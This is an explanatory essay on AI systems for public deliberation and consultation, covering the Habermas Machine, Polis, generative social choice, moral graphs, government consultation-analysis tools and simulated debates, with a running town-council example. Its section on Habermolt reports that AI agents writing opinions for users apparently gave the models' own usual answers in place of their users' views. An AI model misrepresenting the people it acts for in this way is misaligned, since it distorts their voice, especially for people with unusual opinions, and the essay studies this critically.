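The political scientist James Fishkin argues that it is hard to achieve broad participation, political equality and thoughtful deliberation all at once. A referendum can include everyone and count their votes equally, but most voters will not have discussed the question at length. A small assembly can discuss it for weeks, but it leaves out most citizens. The Habermas Machine's developers organised their 2026 paper around this problem.

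Tessler and colleagues note that the amount of text a leading language model can process at once grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. A model may soon be able to process every resident's opinion together. They warn that a system designed to win endorsement from thousands of people might produce short, bland statements, and that nobody could easily check whether those statements were based on opinions the model had made up.

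They therefore suggest working in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would draft a statement for each table. It would then search for agreement within each cluster of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. People could inspect the statements at every stage, which is an advantage over one enormous summary.

However, the seating could determine which minority views survive. Suppose each table's statement includes only points that at least three people made. If two people at every table want flats, 200 residents share that view, but no statement will include it and it will not reach the later stages. If the same 200 people filled 20 tables, 20 statements would include it. A council using this method would need to publish the rule for assigning tables, and it should probably let any table attach a dissent.

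The developers acknowledge that treating people equally requires the reward model to predict everyone's preferences equally well. Language models may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or another language, and getting a resident's ranking wrong is in effect misreading her ballot. The training data came from 2,110 people in the UK on a crowdsourcing platform, too few of whom were over 65. The machine worked as well with a representative sample, but this does not guarantee that it works equally well for each group within the sample. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people the model's predictions so that they can correct them, and asking a follow-up question when the model is unsure.

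The original machine did not assess whether opinions were well informed. The developers suggest adding an assistant that answers factual questions or helps people put their views into words, though they warn that one-to-one coaching could manipulate them. They also accept that people who never meet may not develop the trust and empathy they would in person. In a meeting, the wheelchair user could tell her neighbours about the kerb directly, but if she wrote about it in her opening paragraph for the machine, they would learn about it only if a statement mentioned it.

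The experiments also had no real political stakes. Tessler and colleagues do not know whether people would give honest opinions if a budget depended on the result, or whether some would learn to manipulate the machine after using it several times.

### AI representatives

Even with a quick mediator, people have to write, read and return. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that removes most of this work by letting AI agents take part on people's behalf. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. At intervals she chooses, it looks through the open discussions, joins those it judges it knows enough about, and writes an opinion for her. Agents can also propose group statements. Every agent ranks the proposals, and the Schulze method determines the winner. The user can edit her agent's notes, opinions and rankings at any time, and the site then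 recalculates the result.

By the time of the evaluation, the site's 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions. Low and colleagues used embeddings to score how similar the opinions within each discussion were, with higher scores for more similar opinions.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From its notes, without asking the user | 0.745 | 766 |
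| As an outside agent connected to the site | 0.747 | 107 |
| After interviewing the user on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote from their notes began with the same words. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. Low and colleagues suspect that the models were partly giving their own usual answers in place of their users' views, which would be especially bad for people with unusual opinions. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, though, and users who sit through an interview may differ from those who don't.

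Users are supposed to catch such mistakes. The site emails each user weekly about one of her agent's recent actions, usually the one most likely to have misrepresented her. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many probably never looked. Correcting an agent's notes affects only future discussions, so the user has to find and fix the old opinions herself. Users therefore have more to check when their agents join more discussions.

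The evaluation also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using the same opinions from ten discussions. Two AI judges assessed how well each statement represented the agents' users and how specific a policy it proposed. The site's own method did best on representation, while a model told to be specific proposed the most specific policies. Low and colleagues conclude that a designer has to trade one quality for the other.

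This result is only suggestive because the judges disagreed so much. One found the specific statement more representative than a plain summary in 26 per cent of its clear verdicts, and the other in 87 per cent. The second judge's figure for the site's own method was 93 per cent, so by its verdicts a specific statement is only slightly less representative. No human users judged the statements in this comparison.

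### Do summaries leave out minority opinions?

A mediator's draft goes back to the people it describes, but a summary of a public consultation usually goes to officials, and most respondents never check it. Supporters of these tools disagree about how well they represent minority views. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says that AI tools can arrange thousands of contributions into maps of themes while preserving minority positions that would otherwise be overlooked. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) also favours using AI but concedes that summaries by language models often underrepresent minority viewpoints. Both could be right, because a map with fifty themes has more room for an unusual view than a page of prose.

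*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a controlled test of how well AI summaries represent individual opinions. The researchers asked 1,000 Americans about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI was changing their lives, and had language models summarise each set of opinions. A smaller model then estimated, from 0 to 1, how well each summary represented each person's opinion. To train this smaller model, the researchers had asked 4,500 people to write an opinion and assess a summary. They used four-fifths of the results for training and the rest for testing.

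The researchers identified minority opinions by asking people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and by using software to find opinions whose meaning was unusual. As a check, they also picked opinions at random. The table shows how much lower these opinions scored than the rest.

| Opinions compared with the rest | Tariffs | AI in people's lives |
|---|---|---|
| People said their own view was unusual | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
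| Software found the opinion unusual | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Chosen at random | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.002 |

In a wider test of 18 models on ten questions, the best and worst models differed by only about 0.07 overall. The gaps of a few hundredths on tariffs therefore suggest that holding a view one thought unusual could matter about as much as which model wrote the summary. The groups picked out by the two methods overlapped by less than 10 per cent. Some people who called their view unusual had only said that they were unsure about tariffs, which is a common opinion. The software picked out a person who thought tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race.

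The study's main weakness is its judge, whose scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's own ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is much better than the best general-purpose model's 0.20 or so, but the judge still makes errors. If it is worse at recognising unusual opinions in a summary, its errors explain some of the gap. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better or worse.

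Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, examined summaries that the Canadian government published from its consultation on AI strategy. The consultation collected more than 64,600 responses from 11,383 people. Officials used several language models to classify the responses, had staff review the work at several stages, and drew on the results to write their report. Mahajan compared the six-sentence summary on education with about 2,500 English responses, and the one on public trust with about 2,750.

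Each response's coverage score was its similarity to the closest sentence in the summary. Mahajan counted a response as excluded if its score was more than one standard deviation below the average. By this measure, the summaries excluded 16.9 per cent of people on education and 15.3 per cent on trust. Those totals mean little by themselves, because if scores follow a bell curve, about 16 per cent will be that far below the average however good the summary is.

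The summary excluded 88 per cent of the 193 people whose responses expressed distrust of technology and its oversight, and 79 per cent of the 173 who criticised technology in schools, but none of the 335 who wrote about skills for the digital economy. Mahajan concludes that exclusion is concentrated among people who dissent from or doubt AI.

Some results do not fit that conclusion. The summary on education excluded fewer than 1 per cent of the 304 people in a group sceptical of AI in education. Mahajan's totals imply that the summary on trust excluded at most about 10 of the 415 people in another sceptical group. Yet the same summary excluded half of a group who wanted transparency and regulation, which is not a radical demand. One of its six sentences reported strong scepticism and calls for strict regulation. The summaries may have covered only the more familiar kinds of doubt.

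A low score can also mean that a summary has generalised fairly. In Mahajan's example, someone writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession, and the summary mentions concerns about job displacement. Mahajan therefore treats a low score as a reason to investigate, not as proof of exclusion. Six randomly chosen responses covered the remaining responses about 8 or 9 per cent better than the official summaries did, but real responses may have an advantage because they resemble one another in style. Mahajan also found that only 13 to 18 per cent of people's key phrases reappeared in the summaries, and considers this inconsistent with good-faith compression. That is too harsh, since there were more than 2,000 phrases and no six-sentence text could contain most of them.

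Style seems to matter as well as opinion. Short responses scored lower than long ones, and responses with confident, demanding language scored a little higher. People left out of one summary were much more likely to be left out of the other, even though the summaries covered different topics. A resident who writes "kerb outside the station is no good" may therefore need more help from a reviewer than a lobbyist who writes two pages about accessibility.

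Neither study shows that people would have written fairer summaries. To test that, human analysts and language models would have to summarise the same responses, and the respondents would have to judge the summaries without knowing which were written by humans.

### Sorting responses into themes

Governments often want a count of who said what instead of a short summary. The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes software that has analysed about 200,000 responses. The department runs around 55 consultations a year. It estimates the tool saves 50 to 70 per cent of the time and cost of responding to a medium-sized one.

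First, language models read every response, in several runs, and list the main themes and rarer ones that the department calls "golden insights". Officials and analysts then read a random sample of responses and correct the list. Finally, language models label each response with the themes it mentions, and a theme counts only if most of them assign it. In the council's consultation, one comment might get the themes "access for disabled people" and "supports the clinic".

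The department first tested the tool against lists and labels that people had produced independently. Without human help, it found about 75 per cent of the people's themes. When it assigned a list of human themes to responses, it scored 0.75 on F₁, a measure that falls if the tool misses themes or assigns wrong ones. In real consultations, people corrected the tool's work. Compared with the corrected version, its original output included 90 per cent of the themes and scored 0.93 for assigning them. These consultations involved different questions, which may explain some of the improvement. People may also tend to accept a label that is already there.

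A theme missing from the list can't be assigned to anybody. Francis and colleagues (2024), whose work the Department for Transport cites, had a language model find the themes and then assign them, without correction in between. Its best score was only 0.45. The department focuses human effort on the list of themes. It makes a formal check of the assignments optional, partly because the tool assigned themes well in tests and partly because the department presents the resulting counts only as estimates.

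Reviewers who read a sample of responses are more likely to notice that a theme is missing if many people raised it. With the department's method, they can work out how many responses to read to be about 95 per cent confident that the list has no main theme missing. Suppose the council's staff read 200 of its 2,000 comments, chosen at random. If 100 residents mentioned the housing list, the staff will almost certainly see at least one of those comments. If only three people mentioned the kerb, the chance of seeing any of their comments is about 27 per cent, and if only one did, it is 10 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the three, the staff would have to read about 1,260 comments, and the tool is meant to save them that reading.

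Conventional analysis has the same problem, because the department's guidance recommends building a list of themes from 100 to 200 responses. The tool at least processes every response and specifically searches for rare themes, so it may well find the point about the kerb when a tired analyst would not. But if the tool misses it, the human review probably will too.

The Department for Transport found no evidence that its AI tool's accuracy at assigning themes differed systematically across the demographic groups it observed. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* states that the tool was systematically less accurate for specific groups. The article may have mistaken a question for a finding, since the evaluation was designed to test whether the tool was "systematically less accurate" for some groups.

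The department had good reason to ask, because language models may do worse with slang or poor English. Ashwin and colleagues (2025) also found that models' errors in labelling interviews depended on who was speaking, though not in a consistent pattern. The department's comparison is reassuring about how the tool assigns themes, but it does not show whether the tool is equally good at finding themes that matter mainly to one small group. For example, the tool could correctly apply every relevant theme on its list to a wheelchair user's comment but still leave out a concern about kerbs because the list has no theme for it.

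The UK government's Incubator for AI has evaluated another such tool on a consultation about health and disability benefits. In its *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses, and the tool's labels matched the reviewers' labels more closely than the reviewers' labels matched each other. This is a strong result for consistency, but we would also expect it from a tool that labels each comment as a typical reviewer would, and a typical reviewer may not notice what a disabled person meant.

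### Tests for AI-assisted listening

Beth Simone Noveck, who teaches public servants how to consult the public, proposes five standards for AI-assisted listening in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026). The right-hand column below shows how the council could test a system against each.

| Noveck's standard | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Fidelity to what people said | Ask a sample of residents whether the report describes their views correctly |
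| Preservation of plurality and disagreement | Look for points that only a few people made, and for clear accounts of who disagrees about what |
| Traceability to the evidence | Choose a sentence in the report and find the comments behind it |
| Contestability by the people represented | Have a resident report an error and see whether anyone corrects it |
| A clear connection to decisions | Look for a published account of what the council did about each point |

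The transport department's tool does best on traceability. It links every response to its themes, so an analyst who doubts a figure can read the comments behind it, and it shows users the reasons for its choices. Zaghouani suggests a stricter test for systems that write prose, which is to remove a comment, have the system write the passage again, and see whether it changes. This is stricter because a sentence might resemble a resident's comment even if the comment had no effect on it.

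The evidence on fidelity is good but indirect, because it shows that the tool agrees with analysts, who can misunderstand a comment in the same way as the tool. The search for rare themes is valuable for plurality, but the human review mainly checks that no main theme is missing. Counting how many people mention each theme can also hide disagreement. If 300 people mention parking, half may want more of it and half less, and the count won't show this unless each view has its own theme.

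The tool is weakest on contestability. Officials and researchers do the checking, so a resident who thinks the tool has misread her comment depends on one of them noticing. Zaghouani proposes letting each participant challenge up to three clauses of a draft per round, with more challenges for people from underrepresented groups. Mahajan has released free software with a page where people can check whether a summary covers what they wrote. Either approach would let the wheelchair user discover that the kerb had been left out while the council could still put it back. But she would have to check for herself, and few of Habermolt's users ever corrected their agents.

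The tool cannot meet the last standard alone, because it produces labelled responses and someone else makes the decision. The Department for Transport tells its analysts to prefer phrases like "a dominant view was" to exact percentages, since people choose whether to respond and a common theme is not necessarily an important one. This is sensible, but it lets an official ignore a point that thousands of people made as well as act on a point that one person made. The department would have to publish which points changed its decision, which did not, and why, to meet Noveck's standard.

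## Can a method present several positions instead of one?

The Habermas Machine and most consultation summaries produce a single text, which has limited room for minority views. A council could instead ask for several statements, each setting out a position that some residents hold. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) supports this approach by drawing on Berlin, Williams and the later work of the political philosopher John Rawls, whom it reads as arguing that real conflicts of value should stay visible when people deliberate. With Overton pluralism, a chatbot's developers decide which positions are reasonable enough to include. Four other designs get the positions from people's votes, their written opinions, interviews with them or simulations of them.

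### Polis

Polis is free, open-source software for collecting and sorting opinions. The council would post a question, such as "What should we do with the empty site?", and some opening statements. Residents see one short statement at a time and vote to agree, disagree or pass. They cannot reply to a statement, but they can add their own for others to vote on.

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the software then sorts people by their votes:

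1. It makes a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It fills the gaps with each statement's average vote and drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements.
2. It reduces the table to a flat map on which people who voted alike are close together.
3. It tries dividing the map into two, three, four or five groups, and picks the number that separates them best.
4. For each group, it finds the statements that members are much more likely to agree with than everyone else is.

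In 2015, the organisers of vTaiwan, a public process for drafting regulations, used Polis to discuss whether Uber should operate in Taiwan. After moderation, the conversation had 98 statements and 1,238 participants, who split into a group that favoured Uber and a group that opposed it. The opponents worried about safety and unfair competition with taxis, while the supporters praised Uber's service. Both groups wanted drivers to carry liability insurance. The opponents tended to reject a statement that taxi drivers had bad manners but did not dispute that taxi services could improve.

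### Agreement across groups

The software uses a score called group-informed consensus to find points like the one about insurance. For each group, it estimates the rate of agreement with a statement as (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2). The added 1 and 2 put the rate at one half before anyone votes and stop a single vote from moving it to 0 or 100 per cent. The software then multiplies the groups' rates together to get the score.

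Suppose Polis has sorted 150 residents into a group of 100 and a group of 50, and everyone votes on three statements.

| Statement | Agree in group of 100 | Agree in group of 50 | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the clinic | 80 | 20 | 100 | 0.32 |
| Build the clinic and keep the next free site for flats | 60 | 30 | 90 | 0.36 |
| The site should serve the whole community | 95 | 48 | 143 | 0.89 |

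The plain clinic statement scores (81/102) × (21/52), or 0.32. The compromise scores 0.36 even though ten fewer people support it, because it has majority support in both groups. Support from a majority of the larger group is therefore not enough to rank a statement first.

The third statement scores much higher than the other two but gives the council no useful information. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) uses the term "bridging hypothesis" for the idea that a statement represents people well if different groups are likely to approve of it. It also calls Polis a "minimally reflective process", because people only write down a thought and vote on other people's. The Taiwanese case shows that a statement with support in every group can be specific, since a government can put compulsory insurance into law. But the formula does not distinguish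 a platitude from a real compromise.

The order in which people see statements can make this worse. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations and the software's source code. Polis is more likely to show new statements and statements that people have agreed with. If two statements have ten votes each and are otherwise equal, one that everyone agreed with is 121 times as likely to be shown next as one that everyone disagreed with.

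Passes count against a statement too. Suppose the resident who uses a wheelchair writes that the pavement outside the bus station is unsafe, and most people pass because they have never noticed. By the same formula, a statement with one agreement and nine passes is about 900 times less likely to come up than one with ten agreements. Her neighbours would be unlikely to hear about the problem because they didn't already know about it. A bug switched this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026, and statements came up more or less at random.

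Polis keeps disagreement in its results because it also reports what sets each group apart. The Computational Democracy Project, which created the software, says organisers usually pass on both the consensus statements and the divisive ones to stakeholders, citizens or decision-makers. Bland results are mainly a danger for a council that reads only the top of the consensus list.

### How the grouping changes the result

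Now suppose the council groups the same 150 residents by age instead, with 75 in each group, and age makes no difference to their votes. In each group, 50 people support the plain clinic statement, which scores 0.44, and 45 support the compromise, which scores 0.36. The clinic statement now wins, although no votes have changed.

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes a process that groups people by categories such as age, religion and political party, and scores each response by the level of agreement in the group that agrees with it least. Grouping by votes is better at finding the people who disagree about the topic. But grouping by religion could reveal that most members of a small faith object to something, even if their other votes place them far apart on the map.

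Polis's formula gives every group the same weight, regardless of size. If five residents formed a group and all disagreed with a statement that the other 145 supported, the statement would score only 0.14. This would protect a small group with a serious grievance, but it would give the same power to one acting out of a grudge.

Gelauff's findings suggest that organisers should not treat the groups as facts about the public. Of 114 conversations with a recorded number of groups, 85 had two. Two is the smallest number the software considers, so it would divide even a town that largely agreed. The software starts each new calculation from the last one, so the final groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, the result matched the reported number in 70 of 112 conversations. In 33 of the other 42, the new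 number was higher. Gelauff says organisers should analyse the complete data themselves, but does not claim that the new numbers are better.

The organisers also influence what people can vote on. They wrote a median of 23 opening statements per conversation, and in about half of the conversations a moderator had to approve new statements before they appeared. People are not told when a moderator rejects their statement.

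Polis also does not guarantee that each sizeable group of like-minded participants will get a statement it supports. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compared several ways of choosing a few opinions to represent many, using data from a similar platform called Remesh. No method did best on every democratic criterion. They warn that consensus-seeking methods can erase minority voices, and they found that rules from social choice theory improved representation considerably. Gelauff also cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) in which people felt better represented by a summary based partly on social choice theory than by the Polis summary.

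### Five statements for a hundred people

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) combines rules of this kind with a language model that can write new statements. Participants describe their opinions in their own words, and the system produces a short list, or slate, of statements that must each express a whole viewpoint. Fish and colleagues say that if statements covered only parts of a viewpoint, the slate would fill up with vague, inoffensive ones. *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions* (2024) argues for more than popular comments, because each comment is only one argument in a larger discussion.

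The system puts two kinds of query to the language model:

- A **discriminative query** asks how highly a particular person would rate a particular statement.
- A **generative query** asks for a new statement that a given number of people in a group would rate as highly as possible.

With 100 residents and a slate of five statements, each statement represents 20 people. The system first looks for a statement that a group of 20 residents would all rate highly. It scores each possible statement by the lowest rating among the 20 residents who like it most, and adds the statement with the highest score to the slate. It then sets those 20 residents aside and repeats the search among the remaining 80. After five rounds, it has matched everyone with a statement.

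Suppose 60 residents want the clinic, 20 want flats and 20 want a park, and nobody likes a statement that favours another project. The slate will have three statements for the clinic, one for flats and one for the park. The five most popular statements, by contrast, might all favour the clinic.

Fish and colleagues prove that if the model answers both kinds of query perfectly, the slate has a property called balanced justified representation. If 20 or more residents would all rate some possible statement "excellent" or better, whether or not anyone has written it, at least one of them must be matched with a statement on the slate that she rates "excellent" or better. The same applies at every other level of the scale. This holds for any 20 people, so the council does not have to decide in advance which groups count.

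One well-matched person in a group of 20 is enough to satisfy the guarantee, even if the other 19 do worse. The guarantee also doesn't cover groups smaller than 20. If five residents wanted a wildflower meadow, the council would need a slate of 20 statements to cover them. Covering one resident who knows about the kerb would take 100 statements, one for every participant.

The model must also be able to consider enough people at once. With 100 people and five statements, no procedure can give the guarantee if each generative query covers at most 16 people. But Fish and colleagues prove that random samples are very likely to be enough if people's opinions have some structure, as they would if they varied mainly along a few dimensions. The size of these samples does not grow with the population, so even a national consultation would not need impossibly large queries.

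The researchers reintroduced groups when they put the theory into practice, because GPT-4o, the model they used, was poor at working out which participants could agree on a statement. They had the model rate how far each person shared 50 features of people's opinions, used standard software to cluster similar people, and asked the model to write a statement for each cluster. If the clusters split up 20 people who could have agreed on a statement, the model might never write it. Trying several clusters and keeping the best statement reduces this risk.

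### Testing the slate

In August 2024, the researchers asked 100 Americans for their views on abortion and turned the answers into five statements. Three favoured abortion rights and one opposed abortion. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but support for legal access in cases of special hardship. For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4o all the answers and simply asked it for five representative statements.

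Another 100 people then rated all ten statements by how well each captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). For each slate, the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so as to maximize the average rating.

| How people rated their matched statement | Slate from the full method | Slate from one request |
|---|---|---|
| "Excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
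| Less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Average rating | 5.31 | 5.15 |

The average rating across all ten statements was 2.74, so people did not just rate everything highly. The full method did only a little better than the simple request, so much of the success probably came from allowing five statements instead of one. Americans' main positions on abortion also appear widely in the text language models are trained on, so one town's views on one site would be a harder test.

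To test the guarantee, the researchers looked for groups in each slate whose members would all have done better with a single statement from the other slate. The largest such group had five members for the full method and nine for the simple request, and a violation required 20. This is encouraging, but the test compared each slate with only five alternative statements, while the guarantee covers every statement anyone could write.

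The model's predictions of people's ratings were off by 0.93 points on average. Fish and colleagues therefore suggest that organisers "trust, but verify". Participants would vote on one another's statements as well as the slate, and organisers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a violation. A group of 20 whose views the model had predicted wrongly could then prove the error with a statement in their own words.

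### The moral graph

A vote for a statement does not show why a person supports it. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, complain that when Anthropic used Polis to collect principles for a chatbot, people agreed on comments such as "The AI should be fun". They borrow a stricter definition from the philosopher Charles Taylor, in which a value is a criterion that someone uses in choosing and does not treat merely as a means to something else. For example, a person picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may want it to be open and quiet enough for a close conversation. Only the second criterion reflects something she cares about for its own sake.

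In their method, a chatbot first interviews each person about a specific situation and writes a "values card" describing what they pay attention to. One of the trial's situations was a Christian girl asking a chatbot whether to have an abortion. One card was about whether that chatbot could encourage her to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda. Participants then compare two cards and decide which value is wiser in that situation. Each judgment becomes a link from one card to the other, and the network of cards and links is called a moral graph.

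In the town, a resident might first say "build the flats". After a few questions, her card might read "whether families can stay near the people they rely on". Another resident's might read "whether people can get there without help". A link between two values applies to only one kind of situation, so their neighbours could judge the first value wiser for choosing the project and the second wiser for designing the entrance.

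Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. Of the participants, 89.1 per cent felt the process had represented them well, and 89 per cent thought the graph was fair even if others had not judged their own value the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose towards the top without anyone naming those people as experts. This result is attractive for a council because the wheelchair user's card might win over people who had never thought about getting to the site.

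The method draws on Chang's work, but its use of "wiser" is a problem because someone who thinks two values are on a par, in Chang's sense, has no wiser one to pick. A low place in a moral graph also suggests that a person's view is less wise, whereas losing a vote shows only that it is less popular. Most participants accepted this, which is good evidence that the process can feel fair, at least when no budget or law depends on it. It is much weaker evidence that the winning values were wiser, since a majority can share a prejudice.

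Whether the losing values are preserved depends on how people use the graph. A council could read all of the cards, including those with few links in their favour. A chatbot trained to follow only the wisest value in each situation would again narrow them to one. Klingefjord and colleagues leave training a model to later work. They also say their method is not best suited to situations that are fundamentally about who wins and who loses. Choosing a single project for the site is partly that kind of situation.

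### Thick models of value

The same three researchers and many others have since made a broader proposal in *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025). They want AI systems and institutions to use "thick models of value", which represent values in a structured way and include the reasons behind them. They argue that a record of preferences cannot distinguish what someone cares about from a habit or an addiction. A person may want meaningful connection, for example, but a social media company records only how much she uses its app. Plain written principles have a different weakness, because the AI has to work out what they mean.

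They compare a thick model to a grammar, which limits what can count as a sentence without dictating what anyone says. The model would likewise limit what can count as a value and leave people to decide which values to hold. They hope this would make values harder to distort, give shared values a proper place and help systems apply old values to new situations. The model might, for instance, let a council record that residents want flats so that families can stay together, a reason that a count of votes would leave out. But they describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations.

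The limits on what counts as a value may not be neutral. Klingefjord and colleagues classify "follow the word of the religious leader" as a rule, not a value. Beside it they list a value from the same side of the abortion debate, helping the person find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. A believer who thinks her leader's word is binding may feel that this has replaced her view with a milder one. The method would then have reduced the conflict before anyone compared the cards.

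### Debates between simulated people

All three of these methods need many real people to take part. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that simulates them. A language model proposes a cast of people affected by a policy question, or the user supplies one. Each member of the cast has a social background and an ethical outlook. In the town, the cast might include a tenant on the housing list who cares most about rights and a retired doctor who wants to do the most good.

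AI agents playing these people then make proposals and argue about them under formal rules. An objection has to quote the argument it attacks, and the system treats unanswered objections as conceded. It uses the resulting map of arguments to work out whether the agents have reached a consensus. If they have not, it reports the disagreement as a finding, with the reasons for each position. It also assesses each position by several standards, including the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. A councillor would learn, for example, that the tenant and the doctor still disagreed and which objection had divided them.

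There is little evidence so far that these reports are accurate. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues describe running the system on past policy debates, with web searches limited to pages from before each debate ended. They also changed details of past cases to check that the system was not just repeating material from the model's training data. They publish no figures on how well the system did. They say that its results carry the underlying models' biases, that experts need to interpret them, and that nobody should treat them as a consultation with the population.

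Research on similar systems supports that caution. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tests simulated deliberation against South Korea's 2017 Shin-Kori deliberative poll, which surveyed people at several stages as they learned about an issue and discussed it. The researchers built agents from the participants' data and put them through the same surveys and discussions. They found that three properties were separate, namely whether the discussion looked like good deliberation, whether the agents' views matched the population's, and whether agents changed position because of what others said. A simulated debate could therefore contain thoughtful exchanges and still misrepresent the town's views.

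Disagreement between agents may also come from their instructions. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) describes a system in which a security-minded agent always argues for the first option, a risk-taking one for the second and a pragmatic one for the third. This is a good way to hear the case for each option, but it cannot show how divided real people are, because the designers assigned the sides. Agents that aren't assigned a side may instead be too similar, like those on Habermolt that wrote very similar opinions for different users.

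Before a consultation, KITA AI could help the council by suggesting people it had not thought of asking. If it proposed a night-shift nurse who travels after the last bus, the council could find one. A simulated wheelchair user might likewise prompt someone to check the route to the site. But the simulation would probably mention ramps and lifts rather than the tilt of that particular pavement, which is unlikely to be in the model's training data or on any website it searches.

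### Choosing among the positions

The council can still build only one project. Polis might give it two groups' views and a list of points they share, and generative social choice might give it five statements. The councillors would still have to decide whether to side with the larger group, look for a compromise or help whoever has most at stake. A moral graph might not settle the choice either, because it ranks values, not projects, and two projects may both serve the top-ranked value.

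Readers can also mistake a slate for a verdict. If three of the five statements favour the clinic, a councillor may conclude that the clinic has won by three to two. But the slate shows only that about 60 per cent of participants leaned that way, and the families on the housing list may have been too busy to take part. The participants were also describing their own views, not making the decision, and some might have accepted another project after hearing why their neighbours needed it.

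Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, discuss a similar problem in AI development, where some groups' preferences may deserve more weight than others'. They think the public should decide such questions democratically, perhaps through a deliberative council with expert advisers, so that developers cannot use technical arguments to override what people asked for. They add that formal methods can help evaluate efforts to include marginalised people but cannot replace those efforts. In the town, somebody would have to decide who sits on such a body and whether the councillors must follow its advice.

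## Which institutions keep different standpoints in the decision?

Residents can tell the council things at a meeting that their rankings don't show. The resident who uses a wheelchair ranks the clinic, the park and the flats much as her neighbours do, but she can also describe the tilt of the pavement. If the council stopped inviting residents because software could predict their rankings perfectly, it might not learn about the pavement.

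### Why known preferences are not enough

The philosopher Sandra Harding argued in *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?* (1991) that researchers should start their inquiries from the lives of people at the margins of society. People who work around an arrangement every day learn where it fails, while people it serves well have little reason to examine it. Harding thought starting there would make research more objective by exposing assumptions that the researchers all shared and therefore never questioned. In her view, people achieve a standpoint by working out together how their social position shapes their lives, so occupying that position is not enough.

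The main objection to standpoint theory is that it seems to undermine itself. If everyone sees the world from some social position, critics ask, why should the view from one position be less distorted than another? Harding replied that marginal lives are a source of better questions, and that the answers still have to stand up to evidence. This reply works well for the pavement, which anyone can measure, but less well when the council is deciding whether homes matter more than green space, because no measurement would show whose view was clearer.

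Including people with different standpoints achieves little if nobody has to listen to them. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), the philosopher of science Helen Longino sets out four conditions for effective criticism. A community needs public places for criticism, and its members must sometimes change their minds in response. They need some shared standards, so that critics can appeal to something the others already accept. They must also treat one another as intellectual equals, allowing for differences in knowledge, so that wealth or rank does not decide whose objection counts. A council that collects two thousand comments and answers none meets only the first condition.

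Critics of Longino worry about obstruction, because a community that had to answer every objection would never finish. Tobacco companies, for example, paid for research that prolonged doubt about the dangers of smoking. Longino's conditions allow people to stop answering a critic who ignores all their replies. But a majority can also use this as an excuse to ignore a lone resident who keeps complaining because nobody has fixed the kerb.

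Sina Fazelpour and Will Fleisher apply this kind of reasoning to software in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025). They worry about "perspectival homogenization", in which some step in building a system suppresses differences of perspective without good reason. For example, four people might label the pavement in a photograph accessible, while a fifth, who uses a wheelchair, does not. If the developers store only the majority's label, later users of the data can't find out that she disagreed or ask her why. Fazelpour and Fleisher want developers to decide at each stage when disagreement is valuable, whose perspectives to include, how people should work through their differences and how to record them.

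Many disagreements are mistakes. A person who disagrees with the other labelers might have clicked the wrong button. Fazelpour and Fleisher object only to unjustified suppression of disagreement, so they can accept discarding some labels. But to tell a mistake from an insight, developers usually have to ask people for their reasons, which takes far more work than collecting clicks.

None of these philosophers expects diverse people to end up agreeing. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that societies function despite deep differences that no argument will remove. People can live together without shared objectives because they have ways of resolving conflicts. If that is right, a good way to judge an institution is to ask what people can do when it gets something wrong or decides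 against them.

### Engaged California

Engaged California is a state programme in which residents comment on a problem online, compare possible policies and send the results to the government. It began with people affected by the fires that destroyed much of Altadena and Pacific Palisades in January 2025.

Cosio Moreno and Krumrei (2026) report in *California wants to hear from you* that the state invited more than 3,000 affected residents, who left over 2,500 comments between March and August. In the Los Angeles Times, Jeffery Marino, who directs the office that runs the programme, and Micah Weinberg, who helped design it, report smaller numbers of more than 900 people and 1,300 comments. The figures may cover different periods or reflect different ways of counting comments.

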